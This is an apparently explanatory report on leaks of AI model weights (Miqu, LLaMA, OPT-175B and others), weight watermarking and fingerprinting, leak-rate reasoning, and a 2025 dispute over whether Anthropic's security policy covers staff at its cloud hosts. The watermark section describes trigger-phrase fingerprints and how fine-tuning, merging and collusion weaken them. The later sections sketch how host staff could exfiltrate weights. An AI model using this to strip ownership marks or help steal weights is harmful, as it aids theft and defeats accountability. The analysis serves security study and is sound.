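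The EQ-Bench result that put Miqu ahead of Mistral Medium came from the 4-bit file. It shows that a quantised copy can be a strong model, but not how much performance this one lost through quantisation, because Mistral has not published scores for the original. Another user converted the 5-bit file back to 16 bits. According to Featherless AI's *miqu-1-70b-sf*, the converted model scored 75.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and 67.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

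Converting the file back could not restore the detail that quantisation had removed, but it put the weights into a format that ordinary training software accepts, so people could build on the model. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* is a larger model made by interleaving layers of the converted copy with themselves, and it was still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

Quantisation also makes stolen weights easier to move and use. RAND assumed in 2024 that the size of leading models would make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A 4-bit copy weakens that advantage because it is less than a third of the size, and it runs on cheaper hardware. One user in the Hugging Face discussion reported running Miqu without a graphics processor, on a rented server that cost $30 a month, and getting answers to short requests in under a minute. A developer that sends customers only a quantised version therefore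 does little to limit the damage of a leak.

### What a watermark can and cannot do

A watermark in a model's weights is a pattern that the owner deliberately adds and can later recognise. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes such marks as a way to embed ownership signals directly in the parameters. If every copy carries the same mark, the owner can use it to prove that a leaked model is theirs, but not to identify who leaked it. Liu and colleagues, who cite both LLaMA and Miqu as reasons for their work, note that tracing the leak requires a different mark for each recipient.

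Mistral seems to have disclosed nothing about its watermark beyond Mensch's parenthesis, "(and watermarked)". He did not say whether each customer had a different mark, or whether the mark led Mistral to the customer. He blamed a customer's employee within about three days of the upload, which would fit Mistral having traced the leak through the watermark, but would equally fit a confession or a version of the model that only one customer had.

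Users wondered whether the leaker had quantised the model to remove the watermark. Another participant replied that Mistral itself had given some partners a quantised version, but offered no evidence. Mensch's wording suggests that the quantised version carried the watermark, though no outsider has tested this.

Researchers have since published several methods that can trace a copy. Liu and colleagues designed theirs for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts.

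- The owner gives each recipient a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, which allows for more than four billion codes.
- Before sending a copy, the owner adds a small prepared change to the weights for each symbol. No further training is necessary.
- Each position in the code has a secret trigger phrase. When the phrase comes before a prompt, the added weights push the router towards particular experts, and the choice of experts reveals the symbol.
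- If a copy leaks, the owner enters the trigger phrases and reads off the recipient's code.

In their tests, the method identified every copy correctly with up to 10,000 recipients. Using only a model's output text, as they would have to if someone ran a leaked copy behind an API, they recovered 234 of 240 codes in full. The marked models kept about 97% of their original accuracy on average, though one of the five dropped from 55.8% to 49.9% on a programming test.

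Somebody who leaks a model may alter it first, so the mark has to survive changes to the weights. Quantisation alone is a poor way to remove one. Liu and colleagues rounded the weights that carried their mark and could still read it reliably until the model had become unusable. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also suits models without experts, such as Llama 2 and therefore Miqu. It gives each user a secret key and adjusts part of the table that turns tokens into numbers, so that a calculation with the right key comes out close to zero. The marks survived 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation as well as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

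The evidence on fine-tuning is more mixed. Some methods make the model answer a secret question in a particular way. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its models still gave the planted answer after fine-tuning on two public datasets, and *EmbTracker* (2026), which marks each participant's copy in a joint training project, reported a slight decline on some tasks. But *CTCC* (2025) found that when models carrying an older mark called HashChain were fine-tuned, the detection rate fell to nearly zero on all three datasets tested, the smallest of which had about 6,000 examples.

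Merging models can also weaken a mark. *FPEdit* (2025) reported that its mark survived quantisation almost intact but weakened as the researchers blended the marked model with a growing share of an unmarked one. Their test used two versions of Llama 2, the family from which Mistral had retrained Miqu. Recipients can also compare or average their copies to hide the marks. Liu and colleagues use codes that resist this, but only up to a certain number of colluding recipients.

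Nearly all of these results come from the inventors of the methods, who also chose the attacks. The results are good evidence that a mark can survive ordinary compression, but weaker evidence that it would survive removal attempts by a determined expert who knew how it worked.

Even a perfect watermark identifies only which organisation received the leaked copy. It cannot show which employee took the file, or whether a burglar stole it from the customer, though the customer's access logs might. A watermark also does not prevent copying, and by Mensch's account the Miqu leaker published a watermarked copy. It can deter people who know about it and have something to lose if the developer traces the leak, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service that meant to keep the weights to itself. A developer claiming that its weights are secure can therefore cite a watermark as some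 evidence that recipients have a reason to be careful, but it still needs controls on who can copy the file.

### One employee at one customer

The number of recipients may be enough to explain the LLaMA leak. It explains the Miqu leak less well if Mistral really had only a few selected customers, although each customer is a group of people. As an invented example, suppose 20 employees of a customer can copy the file and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it within a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. With five such customers, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%.

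A customer's managers may intend to honour its contract, but they still have to limit how many staff can reach the weights and notice if someone copies them. Mistral's contract did not prevent one of the customer's employees from publishing the weights. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it required controls on access and copying.

The case is much weaker evidence about a partner that holds a developer's current best model under strict controls. The leaked model was already old, and if "quite openly" means that Mistral sent out the files with few conditions, the customers had little reason to keep them secret. An employee might post an old model out of enthusiasm but never consider posting one that the employer kept encrypted and told staff to protect. Nothing suggests that a cloud company was involved, either.

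If the users' tests are roughly right, the old model still performed about as well as Mistral Medium, which the company was selling at the time. Mistral may have protected the file according to the model's age, when its abilities called for more care. Other developers could make the same mistake with an older model that is nearly as capable as its successor.

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking, but did not say whether Miqu or LLaMA was the arguable case. It could be either, since LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models and Miqu was a compressed copy of a model that its developer had already improved on. RAND could count only known leaks, and a thief who wants the weights for private use has no reason to post them. Turning the count into a leak rate would also require knowing how many restricted releases did not leak.

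## Other restricted releases and the rate of leaks

LLaMA and Miqu both leaked within a year, which might suggest that weights sent to outsiders usually leak. Testing that requires looking at other restricted releases, including any that don't seem to have leaked. Four have enough of a public record to be useful: the image generator Stable Diffusion, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OPT-175B, and OpenAI's GPT-2.

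### Leaks shortly before a public release

Stable Diffusion generates images from text. The start-up Stability AI opened the weights to researchers on 10 August 2022. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company said that Hugging Face would host the weights for people with access and that a public release would follow soon. It did not say how many researchers would get access.

The Stable Diffusion weights were circulating online a few days before the public release on 22 August, and the news site ActuIA reported that people on 4chan were using them to make nude images. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, dated the leak to 12 days after Stability AI first offered a hosted version. She was probably counting from an earlier test, because 12 days after the announcement was the day of the public release. It does not seem to be known who leaked the weights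 or how, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* does not mention a leak.

The recipients had little reason to guard the files, because they knew the weights would soon be public, and their version was only a few training steps behind the final one. The leak also explains little of the later harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes how users got around the model's filters and spread pornographic images, some resembling real people who had not consented, but attributes this to the public sharing of the weights.

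Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B seems to have leaked about a day before its release. The licence (Meta, 2024) gives the release date as 23 July 2024. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, sent that day, reported that the model had allegedly leaked on Hugging Face the day before and that 4chan users could download it. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* reported that a Hugging Face repository had appeared and then vanished, apparently because its owner had not made it private in time.

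Both accounts are second-hand, and neither identifies the repository's owner. If they are right, the cause was a wrong setting rather than a recipient breaking a promise. The owner could have been Meta, a partner preparing for the launch or someone else, so it is unclear whether this was a leak by a recipient.

NewBeeNLP reported that the files totalled about 764 gigabytes. At 16 bits each, 405 billion parameters take up roughly 810 gigabytes, so this was probably the whole model and not a compressed copy like Miqu. People shared it despite its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers removal from sites such as Hugging Face a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. That barrier hardly mattered here, because a day later anyone who accepted Meta's licence and gave contact details could request the model.

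### Restricted releases without a confirmed leak

OPT-175B is the closest comparison with LLaMA. Meta told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in a way consistent with its previous large language models, and OPT-175B was one of those. It had 175 billion parameters, the same number as OpenAI's GPT-3, and *GPT-Free*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described the two models as comparable in accuracy. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta AI offered the model from May 2022 to academics, government bodies, civil society organisations and industrial laboratories under a noncommercial licence. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models.

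By late July more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access, and Meta had granted it to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), staff checked each request by hand for consistency and accuracy before sending a download link. They gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address that matched their institution and described their research in detail. LLaMA's screening may have been looser. In *Discussion LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter claimed to have received the weights very quickly after entering "None" under previous publications.

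Another commenter in that thread pointed out that OPT-175B "still did not leak", although Meta had also restricted it to people who applied. It may have leaked since. By October 2023 the Hugging Face user Neko-Institute-of-Science had posted a public repository, *OPT-175B-NumPy*, with files labelled as the model's weights. On the repository's page, the uploader described converting them to another format on a home machine that had to use about 600 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory, and pointed readers to a licence file.

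Nobody seems to have checked whether the OPT-175B files are genuine, and Meta may have permitted the upload. But if they are genuine and Meta did not permit it, OPT-175B leaked too, and almost nobody noticed. The repository had six likes in October 2024. By the time it appeared, people who wanted a language model of their own could probably get LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single graphics processor, while Meta's code for OPT-175B needed 16.

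GPT-2 went to far fewer outsiders. In 2019 OpenAI published the smaller versions first and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, for nine months because it feared misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) names four partners that studied the model in the meantime: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI gave each partner the model under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text, or both. At most four partners therefore held the weights, each after extensive negotiation, and none is known to have leaked them.

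### Which cases become known

Four of these six models leaked, and a fifth, OPT-175B, may have. Most of the cases are on the list because they leaked, so the list doesn't show that two thirds or more of restricted releases leak.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose developers make 100 restricted releases. Five leak publicly, thieves secretly copy another five, and the other 90 are never leaked or stolen. Reporters cover all five public leaks, but only two of the other 95 releases get enough attention to be remembered. Someone who compiles the known cases finds seven, five of them leaks, and concludes that 71% of restricted releases leak. The true rate is 10%, counting both public leaks and secret thefts. Dividing the public leaks by all 100 releases would give 5%, which is too low because it omits the thefts.

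Nobody knows how many restricted releases there have been. A developer that gives a customer a copy under a confidentiality agreement has no reason to announce it, and the customer has no reason to report that the copy didn't leak. Secret thefts are even harder to count. OpenAI had a similar problem when it looked for misuse of GPT-2. It found very little, but Solaiman and colleagues warned that this did not rule out misuse, since states and other skilled groups are harder to monitor than people on public forums.

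Developers also choose whether to share copies at all. The financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model partly on its own archive and did not release the weights. *BloombergGPT* (2023) gives as one reason that even selective access for researchers "isn't a guarantee" against a leak, and people with the weights might be able to extract the archive's text. The record of restricted releases may therefore omit the developers that a leak would harm most and consist mainly of those that could tolerate one. The recipients of these developers' models may have been less careful than recipients of a more valuable model would be.

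There seem to have been no widely reported leaks in 2025 or 2026 of weights that a developer had given to customers or researchers. The incidents that made the news were of other kinds. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) concerns nearly 3,000 internal documents made public by a wrong setting. Its *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* concerns people who used a model without permission but did not obtain a copy. There may also have been fewer restricted copies to leak. DeepSeek and OpenAI both published model weights in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

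### What an absence of leaks can prove

Suppose a developer did keep a full list of its recipients, and none of them had leaked. How much would that show? Let each of n recipients have the same chance p of leaking during the period, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. A common convention is to rule out any p for which the chance of such luck is below 5%. The highest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

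p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 recipients, this upper bound is about 9.5%. It is not an estimate, since the record is also consistent with a chance of zero. But the developer could not use the record to argue that a new customer's risk was only 1%. If the true chance were 9.5% per recipient, another 30 recipients would have a 95% chance of producing at least one leak.

The calculation also assumes that every leak becomes known. Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully monitor whether users pass weights on, so she regards restricting who may download a model as unreliable, though still a barrier. If only a fraction d of leaks become known, the bound must be divided by d. The right-hand column of the table assumes that d is 0.1.

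| Recipients with no known leak | Upper bound per recipient if every leak becomes known | Upper bound if one leak in ten becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | none |
| 4 | 53% | none |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 668 | 0.45% | 4.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The fraction d depends on who takes the file. Someone who posts weights on 4chan wants people to find them, so d is close to 1. An intelligence service would keep the theft quiet, so d might be close to 0. A long record without leaks is therefore reasonable evidence about enthusiasts and careless employees, but very weak evidence about states. A developer that cites its record has to say which of these attackers it means.

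The bound also holds only if the recipients are independent and similar. If one software flaw would expose either all 30 customers or none, they count as a single observation and the bound goes back to 95%. The absence of leaks at thirty universities would likewise be weak evidence about a defence contractor, and a clean record of six months does not set a limit for the next three years.

OPT-175B shows that weights can leak even when the upper bound on each recipient's chance of leaking them is low. If none of the 668 entities leaked the model, that bound is 0.45%. If the Hugging Face upload was a leak by one of them, and the only one, the bound is about 0.7%. The two figures are nearly the same as estimates of the average recipient's risk, but the outcome for the developer is completely different because in the second case the weights are public.

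### Why six cases cannot separate the causes

The releases differed in several ways that could affect the chance of a leak.

| Model | Outsiders with the weights | Was a public release expected? | Size of the files | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | At most four organisations | Probably, in stages | About 3 GB at 16 bits | No known leak |
| OPT-175B (2022) | 668 entities by July 2022 | None announced | About 350 GB at 16 bits | Possible leak by October 2023 |
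| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Researchers, number unknown | Yes, soon | A few GB | Leaked days early |
| LLaMA (2023) | Up to about 4,000 researchers | None announced | 235 GB | Leaked after a week |
| Miqu (2024) | A few customers | None announced | 25 to 49 GB, compressed | Leaked |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Unknown | Yes, the next day | 764 GB | Reportedly leaked a day early |

No single column in the table explains why some weights leaked and others did not. GPT-2 and Miqu each went to a handful of organisations, but only Miqu is known to have leaked. The leaked files ranged from a few gigabytes to several hundred. Some weights leaked days before a planned public release, and others leaked when no release was planned.

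Penalties might matter more than any of these, but the least information is available about them. OpenAI negotiated an agreement with each partner, Meta used a standard noncommercial licence, and Mistral's contracts are not public. No recipient appears to have been publicly punished for any of the leaks, so it is impossible to say how much a credible threat of punishment would have helped.

Even if the number of recipients, the prospect of publication, the size of the files and the penalties were each reduced to a yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations, and there are only six cases.

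Comparing OPT-175B with LLaMA controls for some differences, since the same company offered both to the same kinds of applicant under noncommercial licences. But LLaMA probably went to more people after less screening, ran on much cheaper hardware, and came out a few months after ChatGPT had made language models famous. Any of these differences could explain why LLaMA was on 4chan within a week. If the OPT-175B upload is genuine, both models leaked, and the only question is why OPT-175B took longer to leak and drew so little attention when it did.

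## Anthropic's 2025 security claim and the dispute over cloud staff

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly claimed that its model weights were secure against a listed set of attackers. Meta and Mistral had never made such a claim about the weights they lost control of. Claude runs on machines owned by other companies, including Amazon and Google. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that these companies could take the weights if they chose to, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy. Two people from Anthropic replied in public, and much of the exchange depended on whether a cloud company's employee is an "insider".

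### The attackers that Anthropic promised to resist

The claim rests on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary policy that the company first published in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. It grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third level, ASL-3, was partly meant to protect models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

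The ASL-3 Security Standard requires measures that make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic reprinted the standard in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on applying ASL-3 for the first time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 14 May 2025, divided the attackers as follows.

| Attackers | In scope? |
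|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes using broad techniques that are not aimed at Anthropic | Yes |
| Insiders with no access to the systems that process the weights ("basic insider risk") | Yes |
| Insiders who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access ("sophisticated insider risk") | No |
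| Insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced | No |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, able to build new attacks from flaws nobody has yet reported | No |

Anthropic said it left out the most capable states and groups because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they could already do.

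Anthropic introduced the exclusion of sophisticated insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. It described the change as a minor revision of a footnote. The earlier footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the requirement had covered an employee with access to the weights who stole them for money. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have found the old requirement too hard to meet, but it may also have met the requirement and changed the footnote for other reasons.

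The change also affects outside attackers, because criminals often enter a network with an employee's stolen password. If a gang takes over a sophisticated insider's account, the policy covers the gang but not the insider. It addresses this kind of overlap only for states, by excluding their use of insiders. On a strict reading, Anthropic still has to stop the gang, which is hard to do without also protecting the weights from the account's owner.

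### What Anthropic required of its hosts

The Security Standard requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard's criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment" with different safeguards. The criteria cover threat analysis, security controls and audits. Hosts are therefore not exempt, but the clause does not require Anthropic to publish the documentation.

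The activation report describes only part of what Anthropic did. The company applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed this protection. It put more than 100 new security controls in place. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weight files are so large, the limit could slow a theft enough for someone to notice it.

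These two controls would do little against somebody at a host who opens a machine and reads its memory directly. When Anthropic discusses physical attacks, it mentions office break-ins and the coercion of employees, but not data centres. It does list attacks on cloud providers among its supply-chain threats, but those are attacks by outsiders, and Habryka had in mind theft by the provider itself.

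The report requires "equivalent security controls" for models on a partner's machines. Its examples include multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, separation from other customers, audit logs, penetration tests and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. It also lists protection against insider threats, so Anthropic had evidently considered dishonest staff at its hosts.

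However, Anthropic published no evidence that the partners meet these requirements. The report does not name the partners, and the certifications and audits it describes concern Anthropic's own security. Anthropic did acknowledge that it was not claiming total assurance against the threats it had analysed.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka reasoned in five steps.

1. Anthropic has promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and that includes teams working for Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
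2. These three companies run Claude in a large number of ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at any of them could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights.
4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably not keeping its promise.

He had sent roughly this argument to Anthropic a month or two earlier. He published it the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia that would bring Claude to Microsoft's data centres.

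Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic's practice did not match its policy. He had long doubted that anyone could predict the company's actions from the policy, and he wanted others to know this before they relied on it. He did not think that using these hosts was especially reckless, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. One participant in the discussion said it might not be, because companies may race less hard if a competitor can steal the result, and because governments could inspect stolen weights to find out whether a secretly developed model threatens them.

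The conclusion follows if the four premises are true, because a company is hardly "highly protected" against a team that can take the weights without much difficulty. The word "most" in "most attackers" allows for some exceptions, but the list of groups in scope presumably specifies which attackers Anthropic means.

### Whether a host could take the weights

Habryka inferred the locations of the weights from where Anthropic's partners sell Claude. Customers could use it in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft had just added it to Foundry, its service for AI models. This is good evidence that all three companies had copies of the weights or soon would, but weaker evidence of how many sites held them, since a cloud company can forward a request from one region to another.

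He had less evidence that the data centres were ordinary. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or access logs that the host could not alter. Even with both, he argued, Anthropic could hardly check whether a host was telling the truth about where the servers stood and what the cameras covered. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that he could not discuss specific partnerships, so this premise remained a plausible guess.

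Habryka suggested that staff acting on an executive's orders could make small changes to the access logs, or redirect network traffic while a new copy of Claude was being set up so that the weights arrived on a different machine. Once a team controls the hardware, it can try to copy the weights from memory while the model runs. Habryka cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference and said that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres. He concluded from the paper's tone and timing that Anthropic's hosts did not fully follow them either. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because a company can also recommend measures that its suppliers have already taken.

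Dave Kasten questioned this premise in a related discussion, where he asked Habryka to name a specific attack. As he understood it, the weights were used inside a trusted execution environment rather than left decrypted on the servers, and a hardware security module, a device that guards cryptographic keys, released the keys only when needed. The machines were in a guarded site designed with dishonest staff in mind. Kasten added that the same companies ran computers for the United States government's top-secret work and so presumably had excellent defences against insiders.

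Habryka answered that the top-secret data centres were separate from the normal ones, where he believed Claude ran. He said that nobody he had talked to in computer security thought data in the memory of a normal cloud data centre would be safe from the executives who ran it. He also said that he was complaining only about a broken promise, not about weak defences. But by his own argument, the promise is broken only if the defences are too weak, so Kasten's question was fair.

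Kasten described the protections as his own understanding, and Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed them. If every machine at every host had them, the premise that physical access is enough would hold only for a team able to defeat the processor's own protections.

Clinton replied publicly that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deploys its models, and had made no exceptions for cloud companies. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's support, and said that if so, he would accept that Anthropic was complying. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly by email that the May update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders, and also made some comments off the record.

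The email limits what the public reply shows, because Anthropic can apply ASL-3 everywhere and still leave a host able to take the weights if ASL-3 does not cover the host's staff. The reply is more relevant to a separate worry that Habryka raised, with little confidence, in a postscript. He had heard that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers weaker than states could now access the weights there. ASL-3 covers criminal hackers who break into a host, however "insider" is defined, so Clinton's statement amounts to a claim that Anthropic protects the weights against them. Clinton offered no evidence that outsiders could check.

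### Whether a host would try

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, doubted that a host would attempt such a theft. He did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executive approval. He also did not expect executives to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

Habryka thought it about 50% likely that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had an espionage team capable of this kind of work. He saw about a 6% chance that any of them would consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. He expected the scandal to be roughly as large as Volkswagen's over cheating on emissions tests, but large companies have done such things.

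He did not show how he arrived at either figure. If only a company with a capable team would try, the two figures imply a 12% chance of an attempt when such a team exists. The 6% is the chance of an attempt on some competitor's weights, not necessarily Claude's, and an attempt can fail. If half of all attempts succeeded, the chance of a theft would be 3% a year.

Karnofsky's doubts about the motive matter a good deal for estimating whether the weights will leak, but less for judging whether Anthropic complies with the standard. The standard requires protection against espionage teams' attempts. If a team could succeed, Anthropic is not "highly protected" just because none is likely to try.

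His better argument was about the standard's purpose. At Claude's level of ability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought this threat called for security that stopped most opportunistic attackers. If Microsoft stole the weights, it would have strong reason to keep them from terrorists. Habryka considered theft by competitors a reasonable worry in its own right, but thought Anthropic could sensibly decide not to guard against it as long as it said so.

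The argument from purpose explains why Anthropic might want to exclude hosts, but it fails as a reading of the policy. A rival that stole Claude from outside would also keep the weights to itself, so the same argument would exclude corporate espionage teams, which Anthropic put in scope.

### Who counts as an insider

Karnofsky mainly replied that the threat Habryka described was out of scope and that the May update had made this clear. Habryka disagreed. He took "insider" to mean an employee of Anthropic or at most a contractor, so he thought that excluding insiders from the scope did not exclude Amazon's staff.

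The wording mostly favours Habryka. The standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, with a footnote on those words that separates basic from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's summary of the same list elsewhere in the activation report has "basic insiders" instead. Whoever drafted these passages was apparently thinking of Anthropic's own staff.

Karnofsky found the wider meaning natural. He had searched for "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought closer to his reading. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to keep their number small and to vet them. This is true of both companies' staff, but Anthropic chooses its own employees and can only ask Microsoft to hire carefully.

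Habryka objected that the wider meaning leads to absurd results. Under it, he argued, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of competing companies, ask them not to use the files, and still comply with its policy because the recipients were now insiders. He said he had discussed the question with five to fifteen people and had met nobody outside Anthropic who shared Karnofsky's reading. Claude and Google's Gemini also gave answers that supported his view. None of this is strong evidence, since he chose whom to ask and a chatbot's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Another participant searched RAND's report on securing weights and found that almost every passage on insider threats mentioned only employees, though one gave them as just an example.

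Another possible defence for Anthropic was the exclusion of about ten non-state groups with a state's resources. Habryka dismissed it because an espionage team inside the host would not need to invent a new attack. But the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, not the method it uses, and Google surely has people who can find unknown flaws and build attacks from them. Habryka's stronger objection is that if Google and Amazon are on the list, so are many other organisations of similar skill, which makes it hard to limit the list to about ten. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on this exclusion in public.

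Habryka and those he had asked had expected the definition of a sophisticated insider to cover 50 to 100 people, but he estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that those who did were outnumbered by people inside Anthropic. Habryka pointed out that the policy's definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights", a much larger category. An executive who runs a data centre can more or less walk up to such a system without having permission to see the weights.

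Karnofsky then said he had actually been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but was still not sure why the policy was worded differently. By then, three meanings had come up in the discussion.

| Who is a sophisticated insider? | Number of people | Is an executive at a host excluded? | What must be true for the claim to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
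| An Anthropic employee with access to systems that process weights | 50 to 100 (Habryka's estimate) | No | No espionage team at a host can easily take the weights |
| Anyone at any company with access to such systems | 2,000 to 3,000 (Habryka's estimate) | Yes, if the executive has such access or can request it | Nothing about these executives |
| Anyone at any company with authorised access to the weights | Unknown; mostly at Anthropic, in Karnofsky's view | Only with that authorisation | Nobody at a host who lacks authorisation can easily take the weights |

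Suppose, for illustration, that each sophisticated insider independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 0.7% with 75 such insiders and about 22% with 2,500. If a security claim excludes sophisticated insiders, a reader who assumes there are only 75 could badly underestimate the risk it leaves out.

Karnofsky's last definition also reopened the question of compliance. If a Google executive has no authorised access to the weights, the exclusion does not apply, and Anthropic has promised to resist that executive's espionage team. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the machines but had no authorised access to the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out, though he said he was not confident. Habryka still thought that many senior people at Google could get the weights out.

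Habryka speculated that Anthropic might avoid this result by treating the heads of its hosts as having authorised access, because it could not use their data centres otherwise. He named Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory. But then Anthropic would apparently not count it as a security incident if either of them downloaded Claude to a personal computer and studied how it worked. Nobody from Anthropic seems to have answered this publicly.

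The dispute ended without agreement. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would accept his reading. Karnofsky was still not convinced that his own reading was the unusual one, though he was not confident either. Anthropic could have made the disagreement irrelevant by showing that no host could extract the weights, but it published nothing that showed this.

Habryka proposed three remedies. He preferred that Anthropic write an explicit exception for its major hosts into the policy, but it could also choose a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Any of these would have told readers what the claim covered without changing Anthropic's security. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. He had also come to think the policy's level of detail was a mistake, because it was hard to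 know in advance which measures would reduce risk the most.

### Version 3 of the policy

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund describe the changes in detail in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, and it no longer defines a series of increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs). But it still commits, whatever its competitors do, to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

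That commitment leaves the old ambiguity in place. Williams and Freund mention neither a new definition of "insider" nor an exception for hosts, although they discuss much smaller changes. If the ASL-3 protections of 2025 never covered a host's executives, a promise to maintain those protections does not cover the executives now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July and still had an appendix of notes on the ASLs, which would be the natural place to define "insider". Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it has settled the question.

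The new policy also makes it less likely that stricter security will soon make the question irrelevant. Anthropic now recommends RAND's SL4, the level that rules out any third-party access to the weights, for the whole industry, but no longer promises to reach it alone. Williams and Freund think this weakens Anthropic's future commitments, but stress that it did not lower existing protections. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it will not fulfil. Karnofsky is similarly reluctant to commit to details. But with fewer specific promises, anyone assessing the security of weights at a host has fewer statements to check.

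Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models. It could use these reports to explain which attackers at a host it expects to resist, and on what evidence. Williams and Freund point out that the system relies mostly on Anthropic's own account. An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (a very high bar) and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version. Another outsider checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but this does not test whether a host could copy the weights.

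### More hosts, some of them rivals

Since Habryka wrote about three hosts, Anthropic has rented much more computing capacity, including from SpaceX, which also develops the competing Grok models. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two SpaceX computing clusters, Colossus and Colossus II. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

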